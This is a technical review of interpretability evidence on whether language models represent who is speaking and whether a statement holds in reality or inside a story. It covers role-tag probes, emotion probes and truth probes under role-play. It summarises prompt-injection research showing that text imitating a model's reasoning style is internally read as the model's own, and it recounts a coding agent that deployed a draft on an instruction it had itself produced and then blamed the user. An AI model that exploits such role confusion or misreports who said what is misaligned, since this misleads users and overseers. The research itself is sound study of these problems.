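# Causal and correlational evidence that language models represent speaker and fictional level

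## What it means for a model to represent and use a frame

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. The text often contains several voices, such as those of a user, the model itself in earlier replies, a narrator, and characters. Some of their statements concern the real world, and some count as true only inside a story. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside such networks, and one question is whether a model has an internal record of these differences and whether that record affects what the model writes. Such a record would represent the text's *frame*, which is the setting in which a piece of text counts as said or true, given by its speaker and its fictional level.

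Suppose a user pastes a short story into a chat. In the story, Mara crosses a stone bridge on her way to an inn, where she tells the other guests a tale about a ferryman's daughter who runs across the same bridge. In the tale, the bridge is wooden. The user then asks, "What is the bridge made of?" The right answer is stone for Mara's journey and wood for her tale. In the real world, where the user is typing, the bridge doesn't exist.

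The answers "stone" and "wood" do not contradict each other here, because each carries an unspoken prefix. *Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) treats talk about stories this way, with an operator "in such-and-such fiction" that people may voice or leave out. On this analysis, a statement is true in a fiction if it holds in the possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and that otherwise differ least from our world, or from what the story's home community believes. If Mara never mentioned what the bridge was made of, her listeners, who know the real crossing, might well assume it was stone. The tale therefore has to state that the bridge is wooden, or the question has no clear answer at that level.

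### Speaker and fictional level

The *speaker* is whoever the text presents as saying the words, whether user, assistant, narrator or character. The *fictional level* is whether something holds in reality, in a story, or in a story told inside that story. The two often change together, since a new story tends to bring a new teller, but they don't have to. For example, Mara speaks at both levels, and each level also has other speakers.

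| | Holds in the story of Mara's journey | Holds in Mara's tale |
|---|---|---|
| Mara speaks | "The bridge is slippery tonight." | "The bridge was wooden, and it creaked." |
| Someone else speaks | The innkeeper: "My grandfather cut those stones." | The ferryman's daughter: "These planks are rotten!" |

Mara also voices the daughter's line, indirectly. But by definition the speaker is whoever the text presents as speaking, so the daughter is the speaker of that line.

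Literary theorists drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Gérard Genette, who introduced the term "narrative level", separated level from voice, and *Narrative Levels* (2014), a handbook entry, collects cases in which one changes without the other. In Boccaccio's *Decameron*, several speakers tell parallel stories at a single level. In *The Canterbury Tales*, the general narrator also tells a second-level tale, so the level changes but the narrator doesn't. Genette's scheme also separates the act of telling from the events told, which the table doesn't show. Mara tells her tale at the inn, in the outer story, and only the events she describes belong to the tale. When she says that the bridge was wooden, the statement's fictional level is that of the tale, because that is where it holds.

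A narrator can also be a character in her own story. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) lists this case under Genette's term "homodiegetic". If Mara's tale began "I was running across the bridge", the name "Mara" would refer to both the narrator and the character, and different facts would be true of each. A model that stored facts by name alone would mix them up.

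### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

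$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. Because layers only add, what one layer writes remains available to later layers unless one of them writes something that cancels it. An *activation* is the vector at one token and one layer. From the final vector at the last token the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and this is where "stone" and "wood" compete.

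The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. It scores each key against the query as $q \cdot k / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the query and key vectors. A softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and attention adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream.

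The model can attend only to earlier text, so it computes an activation for every word of the story without any information about the question that follows. If the activation at the word "bridge" encodes "inside Mara's tale", the model encoded this while reading the story. Otherwise, it either works out the frame at the question's tokens or never does.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

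Someone who reports that a model represents the frame may mean any of the following.

1. The activations carry information about the frame.
2. That information concerns the frame itself and not a *surface cue*, meaning a feature of the wording, format or position that goes with a frame without being the frame, such as quotation marks or "once upon a time".
3. Later computation uses the information to produce the model's answers.

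The first claim is easy to establish. The text determines which words belong to the story, and activations preserve much of the text, so a powerful enough classifier could recover the frame from them even if the model never used it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that is present, information in a usable format, and information that a system actually uses. The signal leaving the retina, for instance, contains the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process it further before the identity is easy to read off. Researchers therefore often prefer a simple *probe*, a classifier trained to predict a property from activations. If a linear probe can read the frame, a later layer plausibly could as well. A property that a probe can predict is *decodable*, whether or not the model uses it.

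Moving from the first claim to the second is harder than it looks. Baker and colleagues discuss cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Judged only by the information it carries, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a scrap of texture all at once. The same problem affects any activation that differs between Mara's journey and her tale, since it also differs between text before and after the word "tale", and probably between plain and fireside narration. More data of the same kind will not help, so the experimenter needs stories in which the frame changes without the cue, and vice versa.

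Testing the third claim calls for intervention, because a model can hold an accurate, easily read record without using it. Researchers therefore alter activations during a run. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. *Steering* shifts the model's behaviour in a chosen way, usually by adding a vector to its activations. *Ablation* removes a direction or component to see what the model can no longer do.

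### Harding's conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for representation that an experimenter can check. A component's activations represent a property Z, relative to a task, if they carry information about Z, the model uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

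Information here means mutual information, $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, which is how much learning the activation h reduces uncertainty about Z. A probe's expected loss is an upper bound on $H(Z \mid h)$, so a probe that predicts Z well puts a lower bound on the information h carries about Z. Harding adds that only a pattern of activations over many inputs has information content, so an experiment needs many variants of the story about Mara rather than just one.

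The test for use is stricter. The experimenter changes an activation so that every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers becomes less certain about Z, while probes for other properties give the same predictions as before. If the output gets worse, the model was using the information. For the bridge, this means removing information about fictional level, leaving information about the speaker, the grammar and the words for materials intact, and checking whether the model still answers "stone" in the right cases. Harding addresses the second of the three claims by requiring the intervention to leave other properties alone. If no intervention can shift one of two properties without the other, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

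To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter moves the activation towards the true value of Z, again changing nothing else, and checks whether the output improves. Suppose the user asks about the bridge on Mara's journey and the model answers "wood". The activations may wrongly mark that bridge as part of the tale, in which case correcting the mark should change the answer to "stone". Or the model may have no mark for levels and tend to give whichever material it read last, in which case there is nothing to correct. Harding distinguishes misrepresentation from the absence of a representation, but the wrong answer alone doesn't show which one caused it.

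Errors about the speaker raise a similar problem. Dwyer, in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent found five typos, then produced the message "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy" and published the draft. When asked about it, the agent answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, argues that such mistakes differ in kind from hallucination. That seems right, but they don't establish that the model misrepresented the speaker. If the surrounding software had labeled the agent's words as the user's, the model's internal record could have matched its input exactly, and the fault would be in the software.

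*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition. It offers four conditions that together suffice for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman leaves misrepresentation out because accurate representations do not always lead to success, nor inaccurate ones to failure. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver who uses only the highways will do fine with a map that has everything else wrong.

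Harding's test works for the first driver, since correcting an accurate map changes nothing. It works less well for the second, because correcting the side streets would not improve a highway journey, so the test would find no misrepresentation in a map full of errors. The remedy is to test more than one task. Yetman similarly objects to tying representation to a single task, when a map ought to help with any journey across the city. A record of fictional level should likewise affect more than the model's answers about the bridge. It should also affect its answers about whether the ferryman's daughter can walk into the inn, and whether Mara gets wet when the river in her tale floods.

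### Why correct answers do not settle the matter

A model that gets the bridge right in a thousand newly written stories can do the task. Yetman uses results of this kind to argue against the idea that language models only look up memorised continuations. He cites Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. After retraining on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree, it still produced legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. Success on new stories about Mara would also be evidence against memorisation, but it would not show how the model arrives at its answers.

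The model could answer without storing a frame anywhere, by retrieving the relevant detail from the text when it reaches the question. If the question mentions Mara's tale, attention at the last token can retrieve "wooden" from the words around "tale" and pass it to the output. If the question mentions her journey, attention can go back to "crosses" and retrieve "stone" instead.

Models seem to work much like this on a related task. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used texts that place objects in seven numbered boxes, then add, remove or move objects, and end with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the". In the open model CodeLlama-13B, they probed the last token before the answer. If the model had kept a running inventory, that token might have held the location of every object. Probes for location, scored on the objects mentioned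 in the text, stayed below 0.3 accuracy, with chance at about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the prompt reached nearly 0.9, with chance at 0.5. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once the query is clear. They also found that models handle removal with a tag that suppresses the removed object globally, a shortcut that gives right answers in many cases. They used this finding to predict failures that existing tests had missed, and then observed those failures.

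He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, studied a simpler task, repeating a name from the prompt, in the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Two groups of layers in the second half of the network copied the name directly from its position in the prompt, and the surrounding words mostly stored no information about who it was. When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the name, the last token's attention to the name fell sharply in two of the five prompt templates, and the model gave answers such as "Mouse" for "Nobel". Restoring the last token's attention to its earlier strength fixed almost all of these errors. The surrounding words therefore helped later attention find the name, even though they mostly didn't store it.

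Rereading is therefore a serious possibility for frames, though these results do not establish it. The location of a peach matters only if someone asks about it, whereas fictional level affects almost every word of the tale as the model predicts it, so training is more likely to produce a running record of the level. A model that works out the frame only at the last token of the question still represents it there briefly. To avoid representing frames at all, the model's attention would have to find the right words without any activation representing the level at any point.

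### Rival explanations

Under other rival explanations, activations differ between the journey and the tale, and the difference may even affect the answer, but it represents something other than the frame.

The simplest confound is local wording. Quotation marks, "once upon a time" or "she told them" may account for everything a probe picks up. Such wording can also appear without a change of frame. For example, the innkeeper could remark that once upon a time the bridge was free to cross, and still be talking about the outer story. Style is harder to remove because it spreads over whole sentences. Mara's tale will probably have a storyteller's rhythm that the account of her journey lacks. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when style conflicts with the tags that mark the speaker, style outweighs the tags, and the model internally represents the text as coming from the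 role the text imitates.

The story mentions stone first and wood second, so a model could answer correctly by retrieving the first or second material, without representing fiction at all. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives evidence that models tag characters and objects by their order in the text, and that later attention uses these tags to retrieve what belongs together. Telling the tale before the journey would reverse the order of mention without changing the fictional levels.

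The same mechanism could let the model look up a character by name, without any record of which story she was in. In that study, the token for an object's state carried the order tags of the character and the object it went with, so "wooden" might be tied to the ferryman's daughter and "stone" to Mara. If Mara also runs across the wooden bridge in her own tale, her name is no longer enough to identify one material.

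The last rival explanation is that the activations reflect the answer the model is about to give. Close to the output, activations may differ between the two questions only because the model is about to answer "stone" to one and "wood" to the other. Tang and colleagues' 0.9 could be explained this way, since the objects in the queried box are exactly the words the model should produce next. Interventions have the same problem, because pushing the model towards the word "wood" changes its answer without changing the frame. A question with the same answer at both levels avoids this. If the bridge spans a river both on the journey and in the tale, the answer to "What does the bridge cross?" is "a river" at both levels, and any remaining difference in the activations must come from something other than the answer.

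## Probes that read the speaker from activations

A researcher can train a speaker probe on any text whose speakers are known, but it is harder to work out what else the probe may be detecting.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies the numbers in an activation by learned weights and adds up the results, which gives a score for each possible speaker. When there are more than two speakers, researchers usually turn the scores into probabilities with multinomial logistic regression:

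$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $r$ is one of the speakers, and $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the weights and constant that the probe learns for that speaker. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose $h = (2, 1)$, every constant is zero, and the possible speakers are the model, the user and a webpage.

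| Speaker | Weights | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 84% |
| User | (1, −1) | 1 | 2.7 | 11% |
| Webpage | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.0 | 4% |

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of $-\ln P(r^* \mid h)$, where $r^*$ is the true speaker. This loss is largest when the probe assigns the true speaker a low probability. In the example, it is 0.17 if the token came from the model and 3.17 if it came from the webpage. A penalty on large weights helps prevent the probe from memorising its training text.

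Two scores are common. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the probe gives the true speaker the highest probability. The other score is the average probability the probe gives to a particular speaker. If the probe gives "model" 95%, 90% and 40% on three tokens the model wrote, and gives "user" 50% on the third, accuracy is 67% and the average probability of "model" is 75%.

Most of the activation also has no effect on the probe's odds for the model against the user, which depend only on $(w_{\text{model}} - w_{\text{user}}) \cdot h$. In the example, the difference in weights is (0, 2), so the first number in the activation doesn't affect these odds. Two activations can therefore be very different and still get the same odds.

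### The same text in five roles

Chat software tags each stretch of text with its role: the developer's system prompt, the user's message, the model's reasoning, its answer, or the output of a tool such as a web browser. These tags can serve as labels for training a probe, but ordinary conversations make poor training data. Users tend to ask questions, and a model's reasoning tends to have a recognizable style, so a probe could learn to detect the style instead of the tags.

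*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* avoids this problem by using web text that has no role of its own. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give the example "Beginners BBQ Class!" in their informal account of the work, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*. For each model, the researchers took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens and made five copies of each, one for each of the five kinds of tag. The copies contain the same words, so a probe can tell them apart only by the tags' effect on the activations. The researchers left out the activations at the tags themselves.

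Position was a possible confound because many models reason before they answer, inside the same turn, so answers come later in the text. To control for this, the researchers put random filler of varying length in the reasoning before each answer, and matching filler at the start of the other copies. They fitted a separate probe at each layer, and their main results come from the middle layers.

Roles don't correspond exactly to speakers. The model writes both the reasoning and the answer, while a tool may return a page that anyone could have written. The contrast between user and assistant is the closest to a contrast between speakers.

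The researchers first tried the probes on one conversation about growing tomatoes, with two user questions and two replies from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning tokens scored 85% as reasoning on average, compared with 3% for the user's tokens and 5% for the answer tokens. With every tag removed, the reasoning tokens still scored 83% as reasoning. With the whole conversation inside user tags, they scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The answer tokens scored 96%, 92% and 92% as assistant text under the same three conditions.

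One conversation is weak evidence, so the larger test used 200 conversations and four models. Real people wrote the user messages, and each model wrote the replies in its own style. The researchers then put each conversation inside tool tags. The table gives the average scores of the user's words.

| Model | User score, in user tags | User score, in tool tags | Tool score, in user tags | Tool score, in tool tags |
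|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

The user's words kept 76–88% "Userness", the paper's term, when they were tagged as tool output. The assistant's words kept 85–98% of the corresponding score. In other tests, probe scores taken before gpt-oss-20b had written anything predicted how it would behave.

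Ye and colleagues report that a linear probe easily separated user and assistant text in every model they tried, but that reasoning was easy to separate in fewer of them. They also note that gpt-oss-20b separates the roles especially well, so the 85% for reasoning comes from a favourable case.

### Does the model take style for role?

Ye and colleagues conclude that the tags and the style both activate a single feature in the model meaning "this is my reasoning". On this reading, the model infers the role from the available evidence, of which style is usually the strongest.

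The best argument for this is that the scores move in the expected direction in response to a label, a writing style and a position in the text, which have little in common except that each is evidence about the role. Writing "User:" in front of a passage raises its user score. Position matters too, since system prompts normally come first. In gpt-oss-20b, the opening tokens of an untagged conversation scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The model's real system prompt, inserted at token 100 with its proper tags, scored about 5% as system text.

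A probe can give tag and style the same score even if the model represents them differently. In the small probe above, only the second number affects the choice between model and user. Suppose the model's tag adds (0, 1) to the activation and the model's style adds (3, 1). Both changes multiply the odds by about 7.4, so the probe gives them the same score. But their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is only 0.32. A later layer that read the first number could separate tag from style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* allows for this in a footnote, which describes the two as the same only "up to overlapping linear projections".

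The training method doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe responds to style either. Because the same text appeared in every role, style couldn't help the probe during training. But the text came from web pages, which seldom sound like a model's reasoning, so training didn't teach the probe to ignore that style. The researchers also kept a probe only if it identified roles in real conversations, where tags and style agree. This check is sensible, but it would discard a probe on which style had a strong effect opposite to that of the tags, so it slightly favours finding that the two align.

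The table above suggests that some information about the tags survives. The tool score rose in all four models when the text was in tool tags, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B it rose from 4.1% to 19.5%. Averages of probabilities can also hide large changes. With two roles, a logit difference of 6 gives a probability of 99.8% and a difference of 3 gives 95%, so a tag could halve the difference and barely change the average. The paper's claim that "the boundary does not exist in latent space" is therefore stronger than these results support. A better test would be to train a new probe on reasoning-style text in different tags and check whether it can decode the tag.

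The right score is also unclear. When the tags are gone, style is the main evidence of who is speaking, so 83% is roughly what an accurate record of the speaker should give. And a whole conversation inside user tags looks like a transcript that a user has pasted in. The reasoning in it was the model's, quoted by the user, much as Mara voices a line that belongs to the ferryman's daughter. The model might represent the quoted speaker correctly and represent the outer speaker, the user, elsewhere in its activations. A five-way probe would miss this because its probabilities must add up to 100%, so it can't assign a high probability to both speakers at once.

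Another possible explanation is that the shared direction encodes what kind of words are coming rather than who is speaking. Reasoning tags and text that sounds like reasoning both make reasoning-like words more likely to come next. In the experiments, style outweighed tags from the early layers onward, which counts against an effect confined to the final layers, but a model may start computing its next words well before those layers.

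Rewording experiments show which features of style matter. The researchers placed passages that imitated gpt-oss-20b's reasoning in user messages, where they scored 79% as reasoning, compared with an average of 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Another model then reworded the passages while keeping their argument.

| Change to the passage | Reasoning score |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% |
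| Replace the phrase "The user" | 65% |
| Replace the five most typical phrases | 60% |
| Turn clipped fragments into ordinary sentences | 42% |
| Remove the reasoning style altogether | 20% |

The paper's main analysis gives 29% for the last case. A leading space also affected the reasoning score. The model's reasoning often opens with "The", and at the start of a section that word has no space before it, which makes it a different token from "The" in mid-sentence. Only the token without the space strongly raised the reasoning score.

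The model's behaviour changed along with these scores. However, rewording a passage changes its grammar and vocabulary, and the model could respond to either without using the probe's direction. The rewording therefore shows that style affects both the score and the behaviour, but not that the representation causes the behaviour. Testing that would require changing the activation while keeping the words the same.

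### Present speaker and other speaker

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied speaker representation indirectly. They asked whether the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 encodes a person's emotion differently depending on whose turn it is to talk.

Researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, and randomly assigned each speaker an emotion, so that an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They prompted the model to show the emotions through the speakers' words without either speaker naming them. They then built probes for 171 emotions, grouping the activations by which speaker had the emotion and whose turn the tokens came from.

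| | Tokens from the human's turns | Tokens from the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

For a given emotion, the two "present speaker" probes pointed in very similar directions, and so did the two "other speaker" probes, but the present-speaker probes were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker probes.

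Near-perpendicular directions mean little on their own, since almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The similarities are more informative. A human's anger during the human's turn is represented much like the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn, although the turns have different labels. In both sets of probes, largely the same emotions are also close together or far apart, which would be unlikely if the other-speaker probes were picking up noise.

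The pattern also holds for speakers other than the user and the assistant. It reappeared when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, and when they presented the dialogue as a story that the assistant was telling at a user's request. The characters in that story speak one fictional level down, but the probes were still highly similar to the originals. These directions therefore don't seem to encode fictional level, though the model may represent it elsewhere.

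The present-speaker and other-speaker directions don't identify a particular person. When Mara talks at the inn, her fear would appear in the present-speaker direction for fear, and when the innkeeper answers, it would move to the other-speaker direction. If half a dozen guests were talking, the other-speaker direction wouldn't identify which of them was afraid. The study used dialogues between two people, so it doesn't show what happens with more speakers.

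It also leaves open whether the distinction concerns speakers. When speakers alternate, the other speaker's emotion is also the emotion of the neighbouring turns. Representations of "emotion in this turn" and "emotion in the turn before" would therefore produce much the same grid without any record of who is talking. Dialogues in which one person takes two turns in a row, and that person's mood changes between them, could separate the two explanations.

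Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model connects emotions with particular people when the text calls for it. They wrote 16 short texts in which two people felt different emotions and a later sentence mentioned both people again. When each person was mentioned again, the vector for that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This fits a model that looks up each emotion when it is relevant, much as models seem to look up the contents of a box.

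The researchers also looked for a running record of each speaker's emotion by training a probe to read it at every token of the speaker's turns. The training dialogues included speakers who hid their feelings, wrote a story or talked about someone else. On held-out dialogues, the probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the condition, and 76% of the time for storytelling, compared with about 7% for guessing among 15 emotions. The storytelling result may not show that the model keeps the teller's mood separate from the story, because when the researchers ran the probe on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They suggested that any lasting record may be nonlinear, or may be stored in the keys and values that attention uses to recall earlier text.

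### Steering with the other speaker's emotion

An appendix to the study also reports the results of steering the model with the other-speaker vectors, using the neutral prompt "Hi, Claude." The model wrote as if it were afraid and asked for help when steered with the present-speaker vector for fear, but wrote "You're safe" when steered with the other-speaker vector. The other-speaker vector for anger produced an apology, and the one for nervousness produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help."

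This is some evidence that the model uses the two kinds of direction differently, but it comes from a single prompt, with one printed reply for each emotion and vector and no reported rates. Several replies make little sense. For example, with the other-speaker vector for surprise, the model welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership.

The vectors also overlap with those for the reactions they are supposed to cause. The other-speaker vector for anger has a cosine similarity of 0.355 with the present-speaker vector for "sorry", and nearly as high a similarity with those for "guilty" and "docile". The apology might come from that overlap, without the model representing anyone else's anger. The overlap itself might come from the training dialogues, which a model wrote. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that this model may have written better dialogues when the two assigned emotions paired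 naturally, as when one speaker is angry and the other is sorry.

Nervousness is better evidence for the other-speaker reading. The present-speaker vectors closest to the other-speaker "nervous" vector are "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated", so overlap alone would predict a more irritable reply, but the steered reply was reassuring. However, the unsteered model also began by offering help, so only the words "Don't worry" need explaining. A stronger test would remove the present-speaker components from the other-speaker vectors, steer again, and count the reactions over many prompts. That test would still change only what the other person seems to feel. Testing whether the model represents who is speaking would require an intervention that changes which speaker the model attributes a passage to, while holding the emotion fixed.

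## Truth probes during role-play, arguments and stories

Researchers can also look for frames indirectly by training a probe to separate true statements from false ones, then changing the frame around a fixed statement. If "The bridge is wooden" scores low during Mara's journey and high in her tale, the frame has affected the activations.

The training works as it does for a speaker probe, with "true" and "false" as the two classes. A statement $s$ in a context $c$ gets the score $w \cdot h(s,c) + b$, and a new context $c'$ changes that score by

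$$\Delta(s) = w \cdot \big(h(s,c') - h(s,c)\big)$$

A new context can raise or lower the scores of all statements, for instance because the format has changed. A single $\Delta$ therefore means little until $\Delta$ for statements that the new frame makes true is compared with $\Delta$ for similar statements that it leaves false.

Many truth probes use statements from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which are short, unambiguous claims on topics such as the locations of cities. Marks and Tegmark warned that earlier probes might have learned features that only correlate with truth in the training data. Fiction adds another problem, because "true" and "false" may not be enough labels. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies statements about invented cities and medicines as neither true nor false in the real world,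 but a two-class probe still scores them on a scale between the two.

### Early evidence that context moves the score

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a statement's score depends on the sentences before it. One prompt tells the model that it is looking at a picture, that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description, and that "The children are wet" is correct too. There is no picture, so the second statement can only be true relative to the first.

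In a companion test with school science questions, they trained a probe on answers without premises. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this probe gave answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting premises. The direction it learned therefore responds to premises, even though its training data contained none.

But it also responded to contexts that should have made no difference. Random characters in place of the premises moved the score about as far as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved it nine-tenths as far. Training on examples with premises cut both proportions to a little over half. A shifted score is therefore weak evidence that the model followed a story's meaning, unless an irrelevant passage leaves the score unchanged.

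Schouten and colleagues also studied premises that the text labels as incorrect. A model could rely on that label or on its own assessment of the premise. In OLMo's later layers, the version trained to follow instructions relied more on the label. This matters for role-play, where the model's own earlier turns may contain false claims.

In a final experiment, shifting a premise's activations along the truth direction towards "false" lowered the scores of statements that followed from it by up to about ten percentage points. Those scores were measured along the same direction, so the experiment shows that one such activation affects another, but it doesn't show an effect on what the model writes.

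### Reversals over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked truth scores through whole dialogues, mostly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, about half of which had "yes" as the factual answer. At each stage of a dialogue, they added a question, filled in "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and scored the activation at that word. They scored both answers, regardless of which one the model would have chosen.

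They summarised the scores as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the other answer. Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and "No" scores 2 while "Yes" scores −3. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, the question subtracts 3. A context that lowers both scores by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged.

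Their first probe, trained on questions with no dialogue before them, failed a simple check. The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day", asked for the opposite of every real answer, and gave two inverted answers as examples. The margin turned negative on science questions that the probe hadn't seen. The probe's "factuality" direction may have encoded which answer was appropriate, which in ordinary conversation is usually the true one. For the rest of the study, they therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by real-world truth, so that a probe that tracked the appropriate answer would get them wrong.

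They then replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Even with the stricter probe, the margin reversed for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general facts. Gemma's own accuracy changed similarly.

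| Questions | No dialogue | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

General facts stayed stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the probe classified general questions well, including in the replayed conversations. But the contrast between topics held across all the layers where the probe worked, so the choice of layer can't explain the contrast. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version showed somewhat weaker reversals, and its 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Letting Gemma write its own side of the consciousness conversation gave much the same result as the replay.

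In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the scores alternated depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role being played and do not reflect a more fundamental change in the model's knowledge. The chakras conversation is consistent with this. When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the margin moved partway back but remained negative.

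Explicit stories changed the scores much less than the conversations had. Lampinen and colleagues used two dialogues in which a user requests science fiction and the model supplies it. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the scores, and one about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name changed them somewhat more. They infer that models adapt more to a role they appear to have played than to open pretence.

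That may be right, but the user asked the questions after the story was over, so they were about the real world. The scores for those questions should not change if the model tracks fictional level perfectly, but they would also not change if it keeps no record of the story's facts. Asking whether people live inside the sun *in the story* would distinguish these two possibilities. A question about Mara's bridge similarly has to specify whether it is about the journey or the tale.

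The causal evidence is weaker. Lampinen and colleagues say they had no straightforward way to verify the causal role of the probed activations, because they read these activations after the answer was already in the text. They instead steered the model at the token before the answer, along a direction that predicts whether the factual answer is "yes". With no dialogue, steering made the model more likely to answer "yes" to all questions. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no" to the chakras questions. On the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect with and without the conversation.

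Lampinen and colleagues attribute the opposite effects to representations that change with context, but the direction may instead have kept its meaning. After the chakras conversation, the model got every chakras question wrong, so it might have been computing the real answer and then inverting it to suit the role. In that case, strengthening "the real answer is yes" would make the model answer "no". The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

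### Historical personas

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key tests on Qwen 3 8B. Their 15 personas were ten historical people, including Darwin and Thucydides, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

Each persona has 120 *era-believed* statements, which are false but which the person would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. The comparison set is 120 *era-false* statements on matching topics, which are also false but which the person would have rejected. A general drift towards "true" would raise both kinds, so only a shift towards the character's own view should separate them.

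With a system prompt describing the character, Llama identified itself as that character every time. Era-believed statements then rose by 0.86 relative to era-false ones in raw probe score, and this gap was positive for all 15 personas. In the breakdowns by category, statements of every kind scored lower in character, but era-believed ones fell least. On Qwen, the gap was only 0.033, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one, and it was positive for nine personas. Up to 32 biographical questions and answers, given without the character's name, also produced a gap, but on Llama it was smaller than the one from the system prompt.

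The researchers also compared three kinds of fine-tuning. The lightest used 300 in-character answers. The second, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer replies that match it, and then trains the model on self-descriptions in the role. The third used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

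To test how committed the models were to a false claim, the researchers put the claim in the model's turn and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama, with the score on the scale from false to true.

| Training | Shift in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
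|---|---|---|---|
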